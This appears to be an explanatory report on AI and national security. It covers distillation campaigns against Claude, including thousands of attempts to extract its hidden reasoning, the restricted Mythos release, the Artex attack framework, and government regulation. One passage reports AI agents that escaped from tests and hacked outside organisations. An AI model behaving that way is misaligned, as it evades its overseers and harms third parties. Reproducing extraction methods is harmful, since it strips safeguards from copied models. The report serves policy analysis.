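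Some state-linked researchers abused "zero data retention", a privacy arrangement under which the AI company doesn't store a customer's conversations. Many businesses want this to protect their secrets, but it leaves investigators with no record to examine.

### Bans and shared intelligence

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Faster bans work better because they make it more expensive to keep replacing accounts. If a fraudulent account costs $10 to replace and lasts ten days, keeping 5,000 accounts running costs $5,000 a day. If the company caught each account within a day, the cost would rise to $50,000 a day, which a government could afford but a small reseller could not.

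Sharing intelligence can stop a banned user from moving to another company. Anthropic passes findings to authorities and other AI companies. In the dating-app case, it alerted the makers of the other models the studio used. But information about a reseller helps only if the recipient acts on it, and there are no published figures on how many operations such sharing has stopped.

### Mythos, Glasswing and the head start

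A company can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, or turning them into working attacks. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Better exploitation helps attackers most directly, but it can also show defenders which flaws are urgent.

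On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The chosen organisations therefore had about two months before others could use a model of this class, and longer before others could use one without the safeguards.

VulnCheck, a security company, questioned how much the defenders had achieved. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because a ledger can lag behind repairs, and the count doesn't show which flaws were dangerous. But if maintainers fixed 200 a month, the remaining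 4,866 would take about two years.

A head start helps most with widely used software, where one repair protects everyone who installs it. But a private company decides who gets the strongest tool first, and it is more likely to choose a large bank than a town's waterworks or a hospital in a poor country. The company and its partners also become more attractive targets for spies, who could steal access to the model or the list of unrepaired flaws.

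The restriction seems to have held so far. A criminal's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model all failed, and by September Anthropic had seen no attempt to copy Mythos. If the restriction did hold, the main weakness of the head start was that too few people were available to make repairs. Keeping the model private for longer would do little about that, but paying more maintainers would make any head start more useful.

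### How distillation copies a model

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the replies and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it illicit when a rival does it secretly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

The most valuable material is the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Claude shows only a summary of this reasoning, partly to make copying harder. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

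Distillation matters for security because a model trained on another model's answers can acquire its abilities without its safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the answers they were trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this danger, since distillation also helps its competitors.

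Anthropic attributes the following campaigns to the companies with high confidence.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Method or aim, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly answered some Kimi customers with Claude and saved the exchanges |
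| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with some of its own customers |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals cover different lengths of time. If Alibaba's campaign lasted the full three months, DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Early counts can also be far too low. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American senators in June that Alibaba's lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The later figure, for an overlapping period, was more than five times as high. Either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic had at first seen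 only part of it.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also exposed other governments' secrets by relaying users' requests. A user probably affiliated with the Chinese army asked what seemed to be Kimi to analyse surveillance video of one person, and the request went to Claude. DeepSeek passed on live credentials for a Russian government database. These users reached an American model without knowing it, so even a state that avoids foreign AI may depend on it through a supplier.

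### The accusations and the replies

The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. A government can be aware of distillation without directing it, so the advisory doesn't establish that these were state operations.

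China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. He is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations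 bought from data vendors.

A narrower dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts replied that he had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Fable's release on 1 July, but Anthropic had launched Fable on 9 June, 36 days before K3. That is still a short time to train a new model, though a developer could add copied answers late in training.

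Anthropic's September report gives much more support to the general charge against Moonshot than to Kratsios's claim. It describes extraction mainly from the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Outsiders still can't check the account records behind any of these attributions.

### Artex after its withdrawal

Artex, the framework that hackers reportedly used against American agencies, shows how little a developer can do about misuse of a tool after publishing it. A Chinese security engineer released it as open-source software on GitHub in the summer of 2026. It can direct almost any language model through the stages of an attack. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer acknowledged the abuse in a statement on 8 October, denied responsibility for users' crimes and eventually removed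 the code.

Artex kept spreading after its code left GitHub. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet records from 1 June to 24 November found 8,427 exposed consoles, the control panels from which people run the tool. Of these, 7,596, or 90 per cent, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate security testers, and the search would have missed consoles on private networks. The withdrawal came too late to contain Artex, though it may have slowed the spread.

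According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition of Artex were still available. Some attackers using Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one attack through a backup service, they tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. For *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere* (2026), Cox spoke to several people who were offering Artex for anyone to download. Independent copies of another abused tool, CyberStrikeAI, also remained online after the security company ThreatBook withdrew its open-source version (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026).

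On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to AI attack frameworks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (FBI, 2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI.) The notice names no state, and the FBI also identified no groups and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The notice is therefore evidence that attackers use these tools widely, but not that any particular government does.

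The FBI advises possible victims to have their systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected computers automatically, because staff may be too slow. It also says an AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices should not be able to send payments without a person's approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI's notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to the activity, but cloud providers reassign such addresses, so blocking them may cut off innocent users.

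### What open-weight models leave of these controls

A commercial provider that notices an Artex attack can cut off access to the model behind it. But when a state runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, no provider can vet the buyer, monitor use or impose a ban. The state can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Other companies and governments then learn of an attack only from its victims or from their own spies.

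The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. The value of a restricted release depends on that gap. If open models were eight months behind, anyone with suitable computers could do in December what only the holders of a restricted model could do in April. Controls on distillation may keep the gap from closing faster, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. Some experts who defended Kimi K3 pointed to its own technical innovations.

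State actors have kept using Claude even though they could run open models privately. They presumably found the better model, or the convenience of a hosted one, worth the risk of discovery. Provider controls still matter for work that needs the strongest models. An open model several months old may be good enough for the simpler attacks that have affected British organisations. Britain's NCSC found that attackers were already pairing their tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

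Open models also help defenders whom Anthropic did not choose for Glasswing. The maintainer of a small software project can use one to look for flaws without asking permission or sending private code to another company. Whether this benefit outweighs the help to attackers depends on what the model can do and how quickly defenders can fix flaws. The developer has to judge this before releasing the model, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

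## What is the national-security case for acting, and what have governments done?

Account checks and restricted releases can't reach a state that runs an open model on its own computers, and they don't keep a hospital working when its AI supplier fails. The national-security case for government action rests on three premises:

1. Hostile states already exploit commercial AI.
2. Essential services increasingly rely on the same AI models and suppliers.
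3. No single firm bears the full cost of a joint failure, so firms spend too little on preventing one.

The conclusion is that governments should set rules for security and resilience (the ability to keep working through a failure or recover quickly).

### How well the evidence supports the premises

The evidence that states exploit commercial AI is strong, because it comes from both governments and AI companies. But most of it shows states using AI as customers, and there is little public evidence that a state has subverted somebody else's AI system. The evidence therefore supports rules against misuse better than rules about how a utility protects its own AI agents. Attacks by criminals are a stronger argument for the second kind of rule.

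Shared reliance is harder to establish. The 2024 survey of British financial firms gives some figures on concentration, but comparable figures for water, power and health care are hard to find. Other kinds of software have often failed at many organisations at once. The premise is well supported in finance, but it is still closer to a forecast in other sectors.

The claim about costs has good theoretical support. Nagaraj and Lee showed why each firm underinvests in prevention when some of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a similar argument about AI developers, whose spending on the robustness of the wider system brings "diffuse benefits but concentrated costs". Contracts can weaken the incentive further. If 10,000 customers each pay a supplier $50,000 a year, and the contract limits its liability to one year's fees, the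 supplier owes at most $500 million. If a failure costs each customer $1 million, that is only 5 per cent of the $10 billion total loss. The supplier would also lose customers, but that does not give it enough reason to be careful.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the rules would prevent more harm than they cause. For example, a rule that made every bank install the same approved security tool would create a new monoculture. The premises also don't establish what the rules should require. Stricter identity checks on customers may hinder spies, but they wouldn't help a hospital whose supplier is down.

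### Objections and replies

Britain's NCSC found in November that ordinary security practice already stops most attacks. This is a good argument against elaborate rules aimed only at AI, but a weaker one against rules in general, because many organisations know what good practice is and still don't follow it. A law requiring utilities to take their controllers off the open internet would help whether or not an AI wrote the attack. Ordinary practice also does little to protect against a defect at a shared supplier. During Microsoft's November outage, customers lost their email regardless of how strong their passwords were.

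Others object that licensing and secrecy entrench large firms. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 25 per cent from one that earns $20 million. Secrecy can add to large firms' advantage. Under a voluntary White House scheme, companies may submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, notes that the scheme uses a classified threshold and trusted partners. A small developer can hardly challenge a threshold it isn't allowed to see. Project Glasswing raised a similar problem, since a private company chose who got a powerful model first.

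The objection is strong against licences for developing models but much weaker against resilience rules for customers. If hospitals had to keep a second AI supplier, for example, smaller companies would gain business.

A third complaint is that AI companies gain from alarm, which can serve as advertising for their models. But regulation isn't always in the companies' interest. Fortune (2026) reported in May that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, played a key role in lobbying President Trump not to sign an order creating a government testing regime for advanced models. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order that made the review voluntary, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026).

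This suggests that large developers prefer public concern about AI to compulsory tests of their own products. The premise about state exploitation doesn't depend on trusting these developers, because the NCSC and the FBI also support it and sell no models. But security agencies have budgets to defend, so their broad warnings also call for some caution.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on resilience

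In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as a transformative technology whose effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They want "a broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment, or making models behave as intended, is only one part. They write that resilience is the most neglected part and "must become central".

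Kapoor and colleagues reach this view partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If a few companies could keep dangerous abilities away from hostile states, governments could concentrate on supervising those companies. Otherwise, governments also need services that survive attacks. The record so far supports their expectation, since the best open models trail the best closed ones by only months. A longer gap would make controls on access more valuable, but wouldn't prevent accidents.

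Resilience also helps when nobody knows what caused a failure. The ability to run pumps by hand helps a town whether the cause is a Russian attack, a criminal attack or a bad software update. The officials in RAND's exercise found that their best response to an attack depended heavily on who was responsible, but strengthening infrastructure made sense in every case.

Kapoor and colleagues' announcement of STABL, a new research organisation, offers an agenda more than a set of tested measures. It doesn't specify how much spare capacity a hospital should have or who should pay for it. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University responds to a critic who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. The essay discusses the downsides of such measures, ways to improve resilience without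 them, and why governments have been reluctant to invest. One likely reason is that voters notice the cost of an idle backup but rarely notice when a disaster has been avoided.

### What each measure reaches

Governments have taken measures covering developers, suppliers, infrastructure operators and relations between states. These measures differ greatly in legal force, and most address either misuse or shared failure, but not both.

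| Measure | Binding? | Enforcer | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for makers of general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission's AI Office | Misuse and loss of control |
| EU code of practice for those models | Companies choose whether to sign | AI Office, through the Act | Misuse and loss of control |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody | Misuse and unintended hacking |
| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Yes | European and national financial supervisors | Shared failure in finance |
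| UK regime for critical third parties | Yes, for designated suppliers | Bank of England and FCA | Shared failure in finance |
| US agency guidance on controllers and AI attacks | No | Nobody | Misuse, with some advice on limiting damage |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No known binding terms | Nobody | Misunderstanding after an incident of either kind |
| Paris Call | No | Nobody | Mostly misuse; alerts could help with both |
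| UN secretary-general's proposal | Not yet an agreement | Proposed independent oversight | AI risks in general |

### The EU AI Act's duties

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. All makers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test for large-scale dangers, reduce any they find, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the computers that run it.

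Most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show it some other way.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

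The AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks, but it has started to use its formal powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent those requests on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

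Those incidents are the first serious test of the EU's AI Act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of these agents had escaped from tests. If the exemption applies, the Act will be weakest when developers are working with their newest and least understood models.

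The AI Office may also be too small for its job. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The Act deals with each advanced model separately, so it barely addresses several models failing together or many services relying on one of them. Hacker and colleagues think an older European law, the Digital Services Act, handles systemic risk better. It imposes extra duties based on reach, covering online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for AI could apply once, for example, a quarter of a country's hospitals used the same model, however much computing power went into training it.

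The Act does have rules for AI in high-risk uses, such as safety components in power and water networks. According to Reed and colleagues, organisations that use such systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, keep logs, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. But the EU has postponed most of these rules until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

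A duty to suspend a faulty system protects people only if the operator can manage without it. If twenty grid companies used the same AI and obeyed this rule, they could all lose it on the same afternoon. The Commission might have good reason to recall a model with a hidden backdoor, but a sudden recall could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because every service that used the model would lose it at once. The Commission would need to know who used the model before deciding how fast to act.

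### The White House Accord

The United States has relied on agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

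*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do, including in cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and make sure the models don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work. Independent board members should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

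The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything.

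Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Public promises still give employees, journalists and investors something to hold a company to, and the Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. An audit could uncover faults. But in Nagaraj and Lee's model, voluntary pledges don't close the gap in prevention.

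None of the Accord's four layers covers outages, staged updates or backup suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the world's largest clouds, have not signed it. The Accord could make a model less useful to an attacker, but it offers little protection to a bank whose models all run in one data centre.

### DORA and the British regime for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have done the most to address dependence on shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important service. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on, and can then inspect those suppliers directly. If one withholds information,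 they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it does so, for up to six months.

DORA can cover AI model providers, because its definition of a technology service is broad enough to include a hosted model. So far it mostly covers them indirectly. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that specialises in AI models. Supervisors can therefore ask whether Amazon's data centres would survive a power fault, but they learn little from this about a flaw in a model that another company runs there.

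Under the British regime, the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England and the FCA then supervise the services those suppliers provide to it. The regime doesn't cover an AI provider that hasn't been designated, even if many banks use its models. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected Britain to designate major AI providers by the end of the year, which would give those providers governance duties similar to those of the firms they serve.

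Both regimes cover only finance. A water company benefits if a supplier it shares with banks becomes more reliable, but it has no claim to be reconnected first after an outage. A supplier that sells to hospitals but not to banks may fall outside both regimes.

### Guidance for American utilities

American agencies published useful advice for infrastructure operators in 2026, but operators don't have to follow it. The August warning about Siemens controllers and the FBI's notice of 5 December deal mainly with attacks, though the FBI's advice on automatic isolation and limits on agents would also keep some accidents from spreading. Trump's June order binds federal agencies but doesn't require towns to secure their pumps. It tells the agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to harden computer systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

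Part of the reason is political. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, industry groups joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. By contrast, the companies that run the main electricity grid must meet security standards. In the EU, the NIS2 directive sets security and reporting duties for operators in sectors including energy, transport, health and water.

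One argument against the water rule was its cost, which is a serious concern for a town with a single engineer. A government that requires such precautions may also have to pay for them. Spending $20,000 on each of 5,000 small water systems would cost $100 million. A national government could afford that, but it is far more than warnings cost.

### Agreements between states

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

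The channel is meant to reduce the risk that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. How much it helps depends on what the governments send through it. In the naval standoff described earlier, officials put the chance of deliberate sabotage at 56 per cent. If a guilty rival would deny it 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 95 per cent of the time, a denial lowers the estimate only to 52 per cent. Suppose the rival instead hands over technical records showing that its software was built only to copy files. If a guilty rival could produce such records 10 per cent of the time and an innocent one 60 per cent of the time, the estimate falls from 56 to 18 per cent. But the records would also reveal a spying operation, so the rival might prefer to stay silent.

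Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

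The promise of alerts is the part of the Call that would help most when many systems fail together, but the Call sets no deadlines. This is a practical weakness as well as a legal one. A hospital in Canada could disconnect an agent if it heard within an hour that the same agent was deleting records in France. A week later, the warning would help mainly with the investigation.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could include countries outside the smaller agreements. But a government is unlikely to let inspectors see how its spies use AI, so independent oversight will probably be easier to agree on for commercial accidents than for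 espionage.

### Who depends on which model?

No measure described here gives a government a full picture of which essential services depend on which models. DORA's registers come closest, but they cover only finance. Under the AI Act, developers must give technical information to the firms that build on their models. This information is necessarily general, because the developer often doesn't know whether its customer's customer is a bookshop or a power company. As Reed and colleagues explain, the service's operator knows how it uses the AI but may not know about flaws the developer has found, partly because companies keep them confidential.

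To fill the gap, a regulator would have to trace each service through several contracts. A hospital can name the firm that sold it a scheduling assistant, that firm can name the model, and the model's maker can name the host. If four in five answered correctly at each step, and their answers were independent, the regulator could trace only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of hospitals to a host. Voluntary surveys would therefore leave many hospitals untraced. The answers would also need regular updates, since a software firm can switch models without telling its customers.

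A complete register would be dangerous if a hostile state stole it, because it would show which supplier to attack to stop the most hospitals. That is a reason to limit access and keep each sector's records separate, but not a good reason to have no register. A capable spy service could work out many of the dependencies without one, while a health ministry would have to discover them during an outage.

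Knowing which systems depend on a shared model doesn't settle who does what when that model fails. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. This is consistent with Nagaraj and Lee, because firms can underinvest in both prevention and response. Drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic planning, Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent bodies where the parties meet. For a shared AI supplier, this could mean deciding beforehand who may order an agent switched off, whom the supplier must call first, and which hospitals get the remaining capacity.
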